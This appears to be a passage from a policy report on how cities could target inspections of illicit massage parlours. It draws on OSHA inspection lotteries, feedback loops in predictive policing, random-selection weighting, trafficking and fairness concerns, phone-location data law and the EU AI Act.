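Each year from 1999 to 2014, OSHA listed workplaces whose injury rates had been high two years earlier. If a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could manage, and software drew that many at random. The shortage of inspectors made a randomised trial possible (AISP, *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary*, 2014). *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compares the workplaces the software drew with those it passed over. Its main sample, from the lists for 2001 to 2010, has about 7,000 workplaces that were drawn and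 9,200 that were not.

An inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, or 9 percent. Conversable Economist quotes the researchers' estimate that this reduction was worth about $125,000 to society, 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA. Local offices did not follow the lottery exactly. They inspected 73 percent of the workplaces drawn by the end of the following year, and 28 percent of the others within four years. Being drawn therefore reduced injuries by only about 3.5 percent, which was barely statistically significant.

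The researchers then calculated how many injuries the same number of inspections would have prevented under other rules.

| How OSHA could have chosen | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Most injuries predicted by a machine-learning model | 2.1 times as many |
| Largest estimated effect of an inspection | 2.2 times as many |

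In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimate that choosing inspections differently could have prevented up to 16,000 injuries over the decade, a gain of nearly $1 billion. Almost all of the gain came from measuring risk better. A safe workplace can have one bad year, so a single year's injury rate is a poor guide, and using four years of records largely solved that problem. Choosing workplaces by the estimated effect of an inspection instead of by predicted injuries added very little. In a test on the lists for 2007 to 2010, choosing by predicted injuries did slightly better, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

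Risk probably worked well because dangerous workplaces have more injuries to prevent. If an inspection cuts injuries by a tenth, it prevents five at a factory that would have had 50 and one at a factory that would have had ten. By contrast, inspectors can close an illicit parlour only once, however high its risk score. The parlours with the highest scores may also be the hardest to close for good. Steady trade raises a parlour's score in the phone-location model, and it may well be a sign of an established operator who can afford to reopen. Nobody has checked this, but if it is true, risk would be a worse guide to closing parlours than it was to preventing injuries.

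The 2023 article counts only injuries at the inspected workplaces. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) studied the same lotteries and also looked at other workplaces. An inspection cut the rate of serious injuries at the same firm's other sites by 2.2 percent over four years, and by 7.7 percent at those in the same region. The study found no detectable effect on other firms nearby. OSHA could treat a violation as a repeat offence if it had cited another of the firm's sites for the same thing, so firms had a reason to fix the problem everywhere. For a firm with two other sites of similar size in the region, the combined gains at those sites might exceed the gain at the inspected site. A targeting rule that counted these gains could select different workplaces.

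These results support tracing spillovers through ownership, but a chain of parlours may share different information after an inspection than a lawful firm does. A factory manager tells head office which guard rail to fix, while a parlour manager may describe the inspector to the other parlours.

OSHA's lists did not seem to change the behaviour of workplaces that were not inspected. Workplaces just above the cut-off for a list were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it, but among uninspected workplaces, injuries were no lower above the cut-off. Johnson and colleagues conclude that a new targeting rule would have little effect on uninspected workplaces. That is reasonable for OSHA, which did not tell workplaces they were on a list until an inspector arrived. The assumption is less safe for parlours, given how quickly the Chilean fish vendors worked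 out when inspectors would come.

OSHA still uses past injury rates to choose which workplaces to inspect. ISHN's *OSHA Updates Inspection Program For Workplaces With Highest Injury, Illness Rates* (2025) reported an update in May 2025, and Safety+Health's *OSHA revises Site-Specific Targeting program* reported that the new criteria also cover some workplaces whose rates rose between 2021 and 2023.

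### Risk against effect in other fields

Risk is a better substitute for effect in some programmes than in others. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compares the two using data from five randomised trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches, and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people at higher risk of a bad outcome benefited more on average, but risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained.

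Sharma and Wilder made their effect estimates accurate by giving the model part of the outcomes in advance. With these estimates, choosing people by effect did substantially better than choosing them by risk. This held even when they deliberately biased the data, for instance by deleting the treated people who had gained most, and when the policymaker cared more about the people at highest risk. But a real agency does not have outcomes in advance, and in most of the trials the recorded information was not good enough to predict who would benefit.

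An agency that closes parlours will have far less data than most trials. It cannot estimate displacement for each parlour, but it might be able to estimate it separately for a few groups, such as chains and single-owner parlours. Sharma and Wilder's results also suggest that the agency should still use ordinary records of past closures, despite their bias, if they are detailed enough to tell those groups apart.

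### How enforcement records mislead a model

Any rule needs fresh data, and much of it will come from the agency's own inspections. In 2016, the statisticians Kristian Lum and William Isaac published the best-known demonstration of what can go wrong, a simulation of drug policing in Oakland, California. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) describes it in detail. Lum and Isaac fed the city's police records of drug crime into the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police. They also used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the algorithm would have sent police mainly to poorer districts with few white residents. Black residents would have been subject to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents.

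Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would discover 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those discoveries to the records. The algorithm estimated a steadily higher probability that the crime was in the places it had already selected.

The Markup (2021) points out that the simulation did not use PredPol's actual predictions, and the company said it did not forecast drug crime. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), replies that Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys measure it without relying on police. Another objection is that people do not always use drugs at home, which weakens the comparison with the survey. But the loop would appear even if the survey estimates were wrong, because it needs only that police find more crime where they look harder. The size of the effect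 is less certain, since Lum and Isaac assumed the 20 percent figure.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the feedback loop with an urn model. One officer covers two districts. The urn holds a red ball for every crime on record in district A and a black ball for every crime on record in district B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district it represents. If he discovers a crime, he adds another ball of the same colour.

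Suppose the districts have equal crime, so the correct share of red balls is 50 percent, but the urn starts with six red balls and four black. The officer never learns the correct share, because the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on luck. That level averages 60 percent and could easily be 45 or 75.

The result is worse if the crime rates differ even slightly. If a patrol discovers a crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent in B, then when the urn is half red, B gains 11 balls for every 10 that A gains. The officer then goes to B more often, which adds more black balls. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run he goes only to B.

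However, this long-run outcome can take a very long time to appear. A rough calculation suggests that if the districts start with equal records and the officer never discards any, B's pile must grow about 30-billion-fold before B gets 90 percent of the patrols. In any real programme, the mistake in the starting records would matter far more. The process is faster when the gap in crime rates is larger or when old records are discarded. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model on the Oakland data, with each ball having a 1 percent chance of vanishing every day. Within 1,000 days, nearly all the patrols were going to the busier of the two districts, which had only about 57 percent of the pair's crime. An agency that retrains its model on only the latest few months of data is also discarding old records.

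Crimes that residents report help stabilize the urn model because the reports come in regardless of where officers patrol. With crime rates of 10 and 30 percent, and reports and discoveries weighted equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the quieter district 18 percent of the patrols instead of the proportional 25 percent. With rates of 10 and 11 percent, the error is only about one percentage point. But they assume that residents report crime equally well everywhere.

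Their correction discounts each discovery according to how often the officer patrols the district where he made it. Suppose he makes 90 patrols in A and 10 in B, and finds a crime on a fifth of his patrols in each district, giving 18 discoveries from A and two from B. Dividing each count by its district's share of patrols gives 18/0.9 = 20 and 2/0.1 = 20, which correctly shows the districts as equal. Ensign and colleagues do this by dropping some records at random, so they don't have to change the forecasting software. In their tests with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected forecasts stayed close to the right ratio, though they were still noisy. No correction can help with a district that the officer never visits.

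Simpler methods have the same problem. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight sets of conditions. They compared PredPol's algorithm with an older method, maps of past crime. The algorithm caught the largest share of crime in seven of the eight and was usually fairer between Black and white neighbourhoods, but its bias grew faster. By the last day, a map based on a year of records was the most accurate in six of the eight. In some conditions the feedback loop sent extra police to white neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias depends on the city's records. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that feedback can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce a model's bias.

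### What changes when the data come from inspections

The urn model goes wrong because it counts discoveries and ignores patrols. An inspection agency can avoid this error by also recording the visits that find nothing. If it finds 18 illicit parlours in 90 inspections on one side of town and two in ten on the other, it can calculate that the rate is 20 percent on both sides. Many agencies cannot do this because they file only the cases that lead to a penalty.

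Closed businesses also leave the list, so inspectors cannot keep returning to the same parlour unless it reopens. The feedback loop instead works through characteristics that parlours share. If inspectors have mostly visited parlours with Asian names, most of the confirmed illicit parlours will have Asian names, and a model trained only on confirmed cases will raise the score of every other parlour with an Asian name. The phone-location model would have the same problem if an agency retrained it on inspectors' finds.

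Good records do not help if the agency stops inspecting some types of place. Suppose that half of the parlours in side streets are illicit, compared with 30 percent of those in shopping centres. There is a one in four chance that the first two side-street inspections find nothing. If that happens and the model cuts the score for side streets to 10 percent, an agency that always inspects the parlours with the highest scores will then go only to shopping centres, and nothing it finds there will correct the score for side streets.

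Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied this problem in insurance, where companies investigate the claims that look most suspicious. In their simulations, always choosing the highest scores could leave the model's estimates permanently wrong, while choosing claims at random, with chances proportional to their scores, made the estimates accurate. With random selection in the parlour example, a quarter of the inspections would still go to side streets, and their score would soon recover. An agency with two inspections would give parlours A, B and C, whose scores happen to add up to two, chances of 90, 60 and 50 percent.

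Revelas and colleagues also prove that a company can update its model without weights if its choices depend only on data it has already recorded and the model has the right form. An inspector who acts on an unrecorded hunch violates the first condition, and few agencies could be confident that their model meets the second. Weighting helps protect against both problems.

Inspectors may also miss violations, as when the Chilean inspectors missed about two-thirds of the illegal hake. Weighting corrects for which businesses inspectors visited, but not for the violations they missed. To correct for those, the agency needs undercover visits to some of the businesses that passed.

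### Learning while enforcing

An agency can build a trial into its ordinary work by randomly choosing some of the businesses it inspects. For example, a hypothetical city has 1,000 massage businesses and enough money for 100 inspections a year. It inspects the 60 businesses with the highest estimated net effects, then uses a lottery to choose 30 of the next 60 on the list and 10 of the remaining 880.

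The draw from the next 60 leaves 30 similar businesses uninspected, which shows what would have happened without an inspection, much as OSHA's lottery did. The draw from the 880 is meant to find illicit businesses that the model has missed.

Before inspections begin, the agency records every business's probability of selection, including businesses it did not choose, because nobody can reliably reconstruct these probabilities later. Inspections that follow a tip have no known selection probability, so the agency logs them separately and leaves them out of the estimates. At the end of the year, it weights each find by the inverse of that business's selection probability.

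| Group | Businesses | Inspections | Chance | Illicit found | Weight | Estimated illicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest net effect | 60 | 60 | 1 | 42 | 1 | 42 |
| Next on the list | 60 | 30 | 1 in 2 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| All others | 880 | 10 | 1 in 88 | 1 | 88 | 88 |

The weighted estimate is that 160 of the city's massage businesses, or 16 percent, are illicit, compared with 58 percent if the inspection results are left unweighted. One parlour chosen by the lottery accounts for 88 of the 160. If the lottery had missed it, the estimate would have been 72, so the city needs several years of draws before it can trust the total.

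To estimate the effect of inspections, the city follows all 60 businesses in the middle group for a year, along with the linked and nearby businesses it listed before the lottery. Observers who do not know which businesses were inspected check whether sex is still sold at each address and whether the old phone numbers lead somewhere else. If half of the uninspected businesses and a quarter of the inspected ones are still selling sex, the estimated effect is a reduction of 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of 24 points. A useful estimate would require pooling results from several years or several cities. Customers who move from inspected businesses to uninspected ones can also distort the comparison.

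The city updates the rule with new figures once a year. It might start by assuming that 40 percent of trade moves after any closure, then use separate figures for chains and single owners once their results clearly differ. It should keep the old records when it retrains the model, because discarding them speeds up the feedback loop.

The city should also decide in advance when to stop. Suppose it plans to review the results after two years and again after four. If by then the data rule out a worthwhile net effect from closing chain parlours, it stops closing them one at a time and tries something else. If the closures are pushing workers into more dangerous places, it stops immediately. The lottery in the middle group can end when no plausible new result would change the list, but the small draw from the rest should continue because the trade keeps changing. The review dates should be fixed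 because each extra check raises the risk of a false alarm. Five checks at the usual 5 percent threshold raise that risk to about 14 percent.

### What random inspections cost

Random inspections find fewer illicit businesses in the short run. Without the lotteries, the invented city would have inspected the top 100 businesses on its list. If the top 40 of the middle group contained 22 illicit businesses, the city would have found 64 instead of 58. In that case, the lotteries reduced its finds by six, or about 9 percent.

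The city recovers this loss if what it learns makes each later inspection about 10 percent more valuable. OSHA could have prevented roughly twice as many injuries by choosing different workplaces to inspect, so a 10 percent gain seems quite possible, although much of OSHA's gain would have come from using old records better. A city that already had excellent estimates would gain less from its lotteries.

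A small random share of inspections may also bring most of the benefit. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulated a policing system under 105 combinations of settings and found that long-run fairness depended heavily on how much crime police discovered outside the hot spots. Moving from the settings under which police found the most incidents to a compromise made the system much fairer, and police found only slightly fewer incidents. Going further added little fairness and lost many incidents. These results are simulated, and the best random share for parlours could be quite different.

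Conversable Economist, though impressed by the OSHA results, also recommends keeping a random element so that firms cannot be sure they will escape.

### Objections from fairness

A lottery sends inspectors to some businesses that nobody suspects. An inspection can frighten workers and drive away customers, and a lawful owner can reasonably object to one done only to collect data. But a ranked list also sends inspectors to lawful businesses, often the same ones every year. A lottery spreads the burden and keeps inspectors' prejudices out of the choice. The city can also make random visits gentler by checking licences and fire exits instead of running undercover operations, although these checks will find less.

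The harder objection is that some of the 30 businesses in the middle group that the city deliberately leaves alone may be holding trafficking victims. But the city has a shortage of inspectors and would leave about as many businesses uninspected without the lottery. If there is specific evidence of trafficking at a business, the city should remove it from the lottery and investigate immediately. The city can put the other uninspected businesses at the front of the queue the following year, though this limits how long it can follow them as a comparison.

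Ranking by net effect can spare the worst offenders. In the example, the agency passes over A, the parlour most likely to be illicit, because its chain would quickly reopen. B's owner loses her livelihood partly because she has nowhere else to go. Owners who noticed this would have a reason to build chains.

The low figure for A applies only to a single closure, so the rule needs more actions to choose from. Suppose a financial investigation of A's owner costs as much as two inspections. If A is illicit, the investigation closes it with only 20 percent of its trade displaced, and each of two sister parlours has a 50 percent chance of closing too. The expected net effect is 0.9 × (0.8 + 1) = 1.62, compared with 1.38 for inspecting C and B. The agency would then investigate the chain and leave the two smaller parlours for another year. If it has no investigators for this, it should at least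 keep some chance of inspecting A, so that the chain cannot count on being left alone.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel acknowledge that machine learning can also make it hard to explain why an agency chose one business over another. An owner could understand a rule based on four years of injury records, which achieved most of the gain in the OSHA study. For parlours, the equivalent might be a short published list of criteria, such as matching phone numbers and ties to parlours that have already closed, with a lottery among the businesses that meet them. The city could also use the random inspections to check whether the criteria are fair. If parlours that meet the criteria in one neighbourhood are illicit half as often as those in another, the city is searching too many lawful businesses in the first and should change the criteria.

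## Rules, rights and accountability

Ranking businesses by the net effect of an inspection still requires someone to decide which effect matters. A mayor may want fewer parlours on the main street, a detective may want to find women whom traffickers control with debts or threats, and a charity may want workers to be safer. All three could support the same closure and then disagree about whether it worked.

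| Goal | What to count | How a closure can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer sites | Addresses selling sex, in the city and around it | The operator reopens nearby |
| Less trafficking | People who escape coercion; traffickers convicted | Police arrest the victims and the trafficker recruits others |
| Less harm to workers | Violence, arrests and lost income, as workers report them | Workers move to flats where no outsider sees them |

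An agency that wants to reduce trafficking needs more than the phone-location score. Shomali and colleagues call finding businesses that sell sex a necessary first step against trafficking, but a worker's tip can lead police to victims without any score. Suppose one illicit parlour in ten holds a trafficking victim. A parlour with an 80 percent chance of being illicit then has an 8 percent chance of holding one. If a former employee of another parlour has told a clinic that the manager keeps the workers' passports, officers should visit that parlour first, even if the score gives it only a 30 percent chance of being illicit.

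### Before a score sends anyone

A city could respond to the same score by sending a licensing officer or a vice squad. A nonprofit worker told de Vries and Farrell that police always went into parlours in tactical gear. A mistaken licence check takes up an hour of a lawful owner's day, while a mistaken raid can drive away her customers and frighten her staff, so a score should justify a check much more readily than a raid. In California, cities may not need any suspicion to carry out a check. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that massage is a closely regulated trade there, which lets cities inspect parlours without a warrant.

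Police need stronger evidence to close a business than to visit it. Officers and prosecutors told de Vries and Farrell that an online review can alert them to a parlour but can't justify a shutdown by itself. The same should apply to a score from the phone model. If one business in twenty is illicit, a score of 0.8 may mean only a 17 percent chance that a business is illicit, far short of the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". The case for closure should therefore rest on what inspectors find, and a hearing officer should not see the score.

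An owner may want to contest her score as well as a closure, because a high score can lead to more inspections even after she has passed one. That is hard with the phone model, which averages 5,000 decision trees, because no inspector could tell her which of them raised her score. The scorecard by Tobey and colleagues is much easier to dispute because it has only a few items. If she loses points over a phone number in a sex advertisement, she can show that the number belonged to the previous tenant, or that someone else posted the advertisement. An agency that worries that explaining scores will teach owners to evade them could wait to explain a score until after an inspection, when the owner already knows that she attracted attention.

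### Why police keep using raids they doubt

Between December 2017 and September 2018, De Vries and Farrell interviewed 44 people, made up of 24 police officers, 12 prosecutors and eight staff of victim services or state agencies. Their interviews are the best evidence on why police close parlours in ways they themselves distrust. Doubts about shutdowns came up in about 90 percent of the interviews, yet shutdowns remained the main response.

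Public pressure is one reason police favour quick shutdowns over long financial investigations. Public complaints came up in 95 percent of the interviews, and one officer heard every week or so from residents who wanted the parlours gone. Another said that answering tips left his unit no time for serious investigations. A quick shutdown satisfies the people who complained, while a year of tracing bank deposits looks to them like inaction.

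Police departments are also organised for quick cases. Tips usually go to vice units, which are used to arresting one or two people at a time. Only 43 percent of the interviewees worked in a specialised trafficking unit or had dedicated trafficking duties, and one investigator had lost detectives to patrol work. Trafficking is also harder to prove than prostitution. A trafficking charge involving adults generally requires proof of force, fraud or coercion, although Massachusetts law does not, and that proof often depends on a frightened witness. A prostitution charge needs only what an undercover officer saw. One officer described the temptation to treat the woman running the parlour as the trafficker because she is the person in front of him, though she may answer to someone else.

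One officer defended shutdowns with the example of a parlour where 90 percent of the workers are there voluntarily and 10 percent are not. Closing it, he said, makes life harder for the 90 percent but protects the 10 percent. Coercion is so much worse than losing a job that many people would accept that trade. But the argument works only if the closure frees the coerced workers. If police close parlours with 100 workers and traffickers move eight of the ten coerced workers elsewhere, the raids free two people while 90 others lose their income. Even that might be worth doing if no less harmful measure would free the same two people.

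The interviews give little reason to expect raids to free many victims. A prosecutor said the women police meet in raids are terrified and do not want to talk. One detective's unit had assumed that victims would identify themselves after an arrest if officers sat down with them, and learned that they did not. Some officers believed that a woman they had arrested would be more willing to talk the next time, but the study contains no evidence of that.

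Raids can also undermine financial investigations. One officer avoided uniformed inspections and early arrests because they make owners careful with money, and he wanted to follow their deposits to the people in charge. An agency that inspects parlours in order of score could easily alert a chain that the agency's financial investigators are watching it. Investigators should therefore be able to take businesses off the inspection list without telling the inspectors why.

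De Vries and Farrell did not interview workers. Some prosecutors and service providers raised workers' concerns, including the lack of help with money and immigration status after a shutdown. But a programme that aims to protect workers should ask the workers themselves.

### The case against crackdowns

States have been giving officials more power over massage businesses. Since 2023, Texas has let its licensing agency close parlours by emergency order. Decriminalize Sex Work's *New Wave of Massage Parlor Crackdowns Fails To Protect Workers* (2025) counts fourteen states, including New York, New Jersey and New Hampshire, that passed or proposed tougher laws in 2025. The count includes proposals, so fewer than fourteen states may have changed their rules. Such laws often allow emergency closures, expand inspections and add criminal penalties for landlords.

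Decriminalize Sex Work campaigns to end the prohibition of prostitution between consenting adults. It argues that these laws make no distinction between a trafficked woman, a woman who chooses to sell sex and a masseuse who does not sell sex. Any of them may be arrested in a raid and then lose her job and home or face deportation. Shomali and colleagues describe traffickers who control migrant women through fear of deportation. When police arrest a worker and immigration officers then detain her, they carry out the trafficker's threat and give other workers a new reason to obey him.

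Asian migrant groups add an argument about race. Red Canary Song, a New York collective of Asian massage workers and sex workers, formed after the massage worker Yang Song fell to her death during an undercover police operation in Queens in 2017. It opposes police rescues of workers and says licensing rules punish migrants who lack the money or English to qualify. If so, a missing licence is a poor sign of exploitation. Detection models that score a business on an "Asian" name or its owner's ethnicity can lead to unequal treatment even if every inspector is fair.

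Decriminalize Sex Work says that no evidence shows these laws reduce trafficking. But almost nobody has measured trafficking before and after such a law, so there would be little evidence even if the laws worked. The lack of before-and-after measurement also weakens its claim that the laws leave workers more isolated, although what prosecutors and service providers told de Vries and Farrell gives that claim some support. Repealing the prostitution laws would remove one threat that traffickers use, but it would not protect migrants from deportation, and somebody would still have to look for coerced workers.

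### The case for going through landlords

The Network and the prosecutors who work with it think they can avoid most of this harm by writing to landlords. A landlord is easy to find, owns a building that can't be moved, and can end the business without anyone arresting a worker. A letter also costs far less than an undercover operation. By The Network's count, landlords evict about 55 percent of the parlours named in the letters.

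The letters work because a lawsuit may follow. An officer told de Vries and Farrell that police first warn the landowner and come back later. If the owner has done nothing, the police sue, and the resulting injunction makes the property hard to lease or sell. This threat gives a landlord who ignored the parlour while it paid the rent a strong reason to act.

Landlords decide whether a tenant stays, and they have no reason to weigh the evidence carefully. If prosecutors write to 100 landlords and are wrong about 20 of the tenants, and landlords evict 55 percent of tenants whether or not the prosecutors are right, 11 lawful businesses lose their premises. A tenant can fight an eviction in court, but can seldom do anything if the landlord declines to renew the lease. Landlords may also become reluctant to rent to Asian women who want to open a massage business. Although nobody arrests the workers,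 some may lose their housing along with their jobs.

Prosecutors could reduce these harms by writing to a landlord only when they have enough evidence to sue, and by sending the tenant a copy and giving her a few weeks to reply. They would send fewer letters, but landlords would have more reason to believe each one. An outreach worker should visit the tenant before the eviction, while her address is still known.

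### Demanding phone data

An American agency can demand location data from a company or buy it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court made clear that the amendment covers demands for even short periods of phone-location data.

The case began with the robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. Google first supplied anonymous data on every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. It then gave police two hours of movements for a smaller group of phones, and finally the names of three users. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

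In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held that police had carried out a search when they obtained location data from Google. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a majority of five, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result because he considers a person's location record to be his property. The government argued that two hours of movements reveal little about a person's life. Kagan replied that even one trip can be private, and borrowed a list of examples that includes visits to a psychiatrist, a strip club and a by-the-hour motel. She doubted that a warrant-free period could work, asking whether police who were allowed six hours of data could request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. The government also argued that users had voluntarily given the data to Google, but the majority held that people do not give up their privacy by using their phones in ordinary ways.

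Justice Samuel Alito dissented, stressing that the period was short, that the fence was centred on a public place and that Chatrie had opted in to Google's service. He also thought the ruling would achieve little, because Google has since moved these records onto users' phones and says it can no longer answer such warrants. But other companies still hold location data. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose app may collect customers' precise location.

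The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to a lower court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that the later steps broke the law because no judge supervised the choice of whose movements police could see. A federal appeals court covering Texas and neighbouring states had already ruled that all geofence warrants are unconstitutional, and Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* concludes that *Chatrie* seems to leave that ruling intact.

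A geofence around a suspected parlour would record its customers and workers, and probably people in the flats above. Police who want that information from an app company will now normally need a warrant, which requires probable cause. A risk score alone is unlikely to establish probable cause, and a licensing inspector is not investigating a crime.

### Buying phone data

According to Resch's *Surveillance for Sale*, no court seems to have directly decided whether the government needs a warrant to buy location data. Weather, navigation, dating and other apps pass on their users' locations, either through code that data brokers pay developers to include or through automated auctions for advertising space. Federal agencies have bought such data for years. The Brennan Center (2026), which opposes the practice, explains that government lawyers interpret a Supreme Court ruling on phone records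 as applying only to data that the government compels a company to hand over.

A reasonable argument for that reading is that a broker that sells to any advertiser has chosen to sell, and it seems odd to forbid police to look at what a shoe company can buy. Senator Tom Cotton has defended the FBI's purchases on similar grounds, according to Ban the Cams' *FBI is buying data that can be used to track people, Patel says* (2026). But people whose phones supply the data seldom know that brokers are selling it, so they have not meaningfully agreed to the sale. Resch argues that *Chatrie* makes the purchases harder to defend, since police may now need a warrant to demand two hours of a person's movements but can buy months of them without one.

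Reformers tried to add a warrant requirement when Section 702, a major foreign-surveillance power, came up for renewal, but it lapsed in June 2026 before Congress had added one. In August, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, was still urging senators to advance the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would ban government agencies from buying Americans' sensitive information from data brokers.

Since October 2025, Montana's state and local agencies have generally needed a warrant, an investigative subpoena or the person's consent to obtain sensitive data that they could previously buy, according to Feet in 2 Worlds. The statute, Montana Code Annotated's *Governmental entities may not purchase data* (2025), covers precise geolocation data and pseudonymous data, in which a code replaces the person's name. Colorado considered a similar bill in 2026, with an exception for emergencies. Ventrelli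 (2026) reported in *Bill Targeting Government Purchase of Personal Data Faces Law Enforcement Opposition* that prosecutors warned the bill could hamper investigations. The Colorado General Assembly (2026) lists it among the measures that did not become law.

The phone model needs only weekly totals for each business, which an agency could probably buy legally in most states, and perhaps in Montana too. But the totals show which small census areas visitors live in. If a parlour has one regular visitor from a remote area with a few hundred homes, someone who knows the area might guess who he is.

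Shomali and colleagues say that any practical use of the model would need institutional oversight and privacy safeguards. An outside body could hold the data and give the agency only the scores. The rules should also forbid investigators to follow up a high score by demanding or buying individual visitors' phone records without a warrant.

### New York's padlocks in court

New York City allowed its sheriff to padlock a cannabis shop before the owner had a hearing. According to Sheriff Miranda in citymeetings.nyc's *Hearing process for padlocked stores* (2024), the owner was entitled to a hearing within five business days at the Office of Administrative Trials and Hearings, the city's tribunal, and the sheriff had to make a final decision within four business days of the tribunal's recommendation.

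Under the law, as the New York courts (2026) describe it, the hearing officer makes the tribunal's final decision on the summons but only advises on whether the sheriff's office sealed the shop properly. The weakness was that the sheriff did not have to follow this advice, so the office that had ordered the padlock also decided whether it stayed on.

In one case before the New York courts, the hearing officer found that the sheriff's office had not proved any unlicensed sales, and that any such sales would have been too minor to threaten public health. The sheriff still ordered the shop to stay sealed for a year. He did the same in another case, where inspectors had found no cannabis. Brosnan (2024) reported in *Alleged Due Process Violations Threaten NYC's Crackdown* that five licensed hemp companies also sued, alleging that he had refused to lift a seal after the tribunal ruled against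 the city.

In October 2024 Kevin Kerrigan, a state judge in Queens, ruled for a shop that the sheriff had kept sealed against the tribunal's advice. He wrote that if the final decision-maker can disregard the hearing, the owner has no meaningful opportunity to be heard. He called such hearings "useless, or even a potential farce" (Fortune, 2024). The city appealed.

Federal courts have been more favorable to the city. In March 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken dismissed a suit by 27 unlicensed retailers and found the crackdown constitutional (MJBizDaily, *New York City scores court victory against shuttered illicit marijuana operators*, 2025). Both rulings can stand, because a scheme may be constitutional overall and still treat a particular owner unfairly, and a federal trial judge's ruling does not bind state judges. In February 2026 two business owners were asking a federal appeals court to stop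 the city from enforcing its cannabis laws against their club, and city officials replied that the owners lacked standing (Curley, *NYC Officials Urge 2nd Circ. Not To Block Pot Enforcement*, 2026).

The dispute also affected enforcement. City government sources believed the sheriff had almost stopped padlocking shops during the appeal, according to West Side Spirit's *Is Illegal Pot Shop Crackdown Sputtering as City Appeals a Court Decision?* (2025). That may partly explain why inspections fell so steeply after September 2024. The city's Department of Investigation had searched the sheriff's office that September over cash seized in the raids, according to the same report.

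Padlocking a shop before a hearing can be justified, since an owner with a week's notice could clear the shelves. But a tribunal independent of the sheriff should make the final decision, and either side should be able to appeal to a judge. These safeguards matter even more when an agency uses risk scores, because officials who trust the model may explain away an inspection that found nothing.

### The European Union's rules

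Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to predict, solely from profiling or an assessment of personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

The ban concerns people, so it generally doesn't reach scores for businesses or places. The European Commission's guidelines also interpret it this way. The Act's preamble gives two examples of what remains lawful: using suspicious transactions to estimate the risk of fraud by companies, and using known trafficking routes to predict where customs officers will find drugs.

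The distinction between scoring a business and scoring a person is weak for very small businesses. A score for a parlour with one owner and no staff is, in practice, a score for the owner. If a model relied mainly on the owner's nationality and home address, the agency would be predicting a person's offending from a profile, whatever it called the output. A court might well see it that way, and an agency would be wise to leave out such features.

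For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act also sets duties such as human oversight, record-keeping and data quality controls. These systems include police tools that assess a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim of crime. A model that predicts which workers are trafficking victims would therefore probably be high-risk, while a model that scores only premises may not be. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for police tools to December 2027. Until then, a European city could adopt the safeguards voluntarily.

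### What became of earlier policing tools

Cities have dropped several tools that predict crime. Chicago's police scored people by their risk of being involved in a shooting, but had stopped using the scores by January 2020, when the city's inspector general reported that they were unreliable. In Los Angeles, the police department's inspector general reviewed two programmes in 2019, one listing supposed chronic offenders and one using PredPol's forecasts of where crime would happen. He found that officers had chosen people for the offender list inconsistently, and he could not establish whether PredPol had reduced crime. The department ended the first programme that year and PredPol in 2020, citing its budget. Santa Cruz, California, then became the first American city to ban predictive policing.

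The Markup compared more than 23,000 of the company's 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with reported crimes and found that fewer than one in 200 matched. The company closed in 2023.

Kent Police in England stopped using PredPol in 2018, after five years. A superintendent said the software had a good record of predicting where crime would happen, but it was harder to show that the police had used the predictions to reduce it. The effect on crime was still unknown because nobody had set up a comparison that could measure it.

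An ethics committee in the West Midlands had more influence. It reviews the police force's data projects and publishes its advice. In 2020 developers found a coding error in a tool meant to predict who would commit serious violence, and the tool's accuracy fell sharply when they corrected it. The committee advised against continuing, and the force never used the tool.

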